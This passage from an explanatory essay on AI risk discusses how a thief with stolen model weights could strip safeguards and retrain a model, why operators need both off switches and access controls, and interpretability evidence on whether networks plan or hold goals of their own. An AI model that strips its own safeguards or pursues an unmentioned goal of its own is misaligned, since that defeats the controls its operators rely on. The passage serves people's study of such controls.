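A thief who copies the file can connect the model to any tools she likes, leave out the original operator's safeguards, and run as many instances as she can afford. She can also retrain it, and the insecure-code experiment suggests that a few thousand examples can change a model's character, even by accident. None of this requires the file to want anything or to be an agent.

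Distinguishing the rows of the first table helps when deciding what to switch off. An operator who stops every conversation has stopped every running system, but she still has the weights and can start again later. If she deletes the file instead, a server that has already loaded the weights into memory may keep answering. If a copy has been stolen, the thief's system will keep running even if she does both. Operators therefore need both an off switch, which protects against a running system, and locks and access controls, which protect against future ones.

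### Does the network plan?

Turner wanted researchers to investigate whether a trained network plans before they used the word "agent", and distinguishing a policy from the system that runs it doesn't answer that question. The evidence comes from looking inside networks and watching what systems do. The rabbit experiment suggests that Claude can choose the end of a line before writing the beginning. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 list, in order, the changes it would make to a game's mechanisms, and record where things were and how they interacted. That is planning in a fairly ordinary sense, though the notes alone don't prove that the network used them to choose its moves. Neither result shows that a network has a goal of its own that lasts beyond the poem or the game. To look for one, researchers could give the same model many unrelated tasks and check whether its choices keep favouring some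 outcome that none of the instructions mention.
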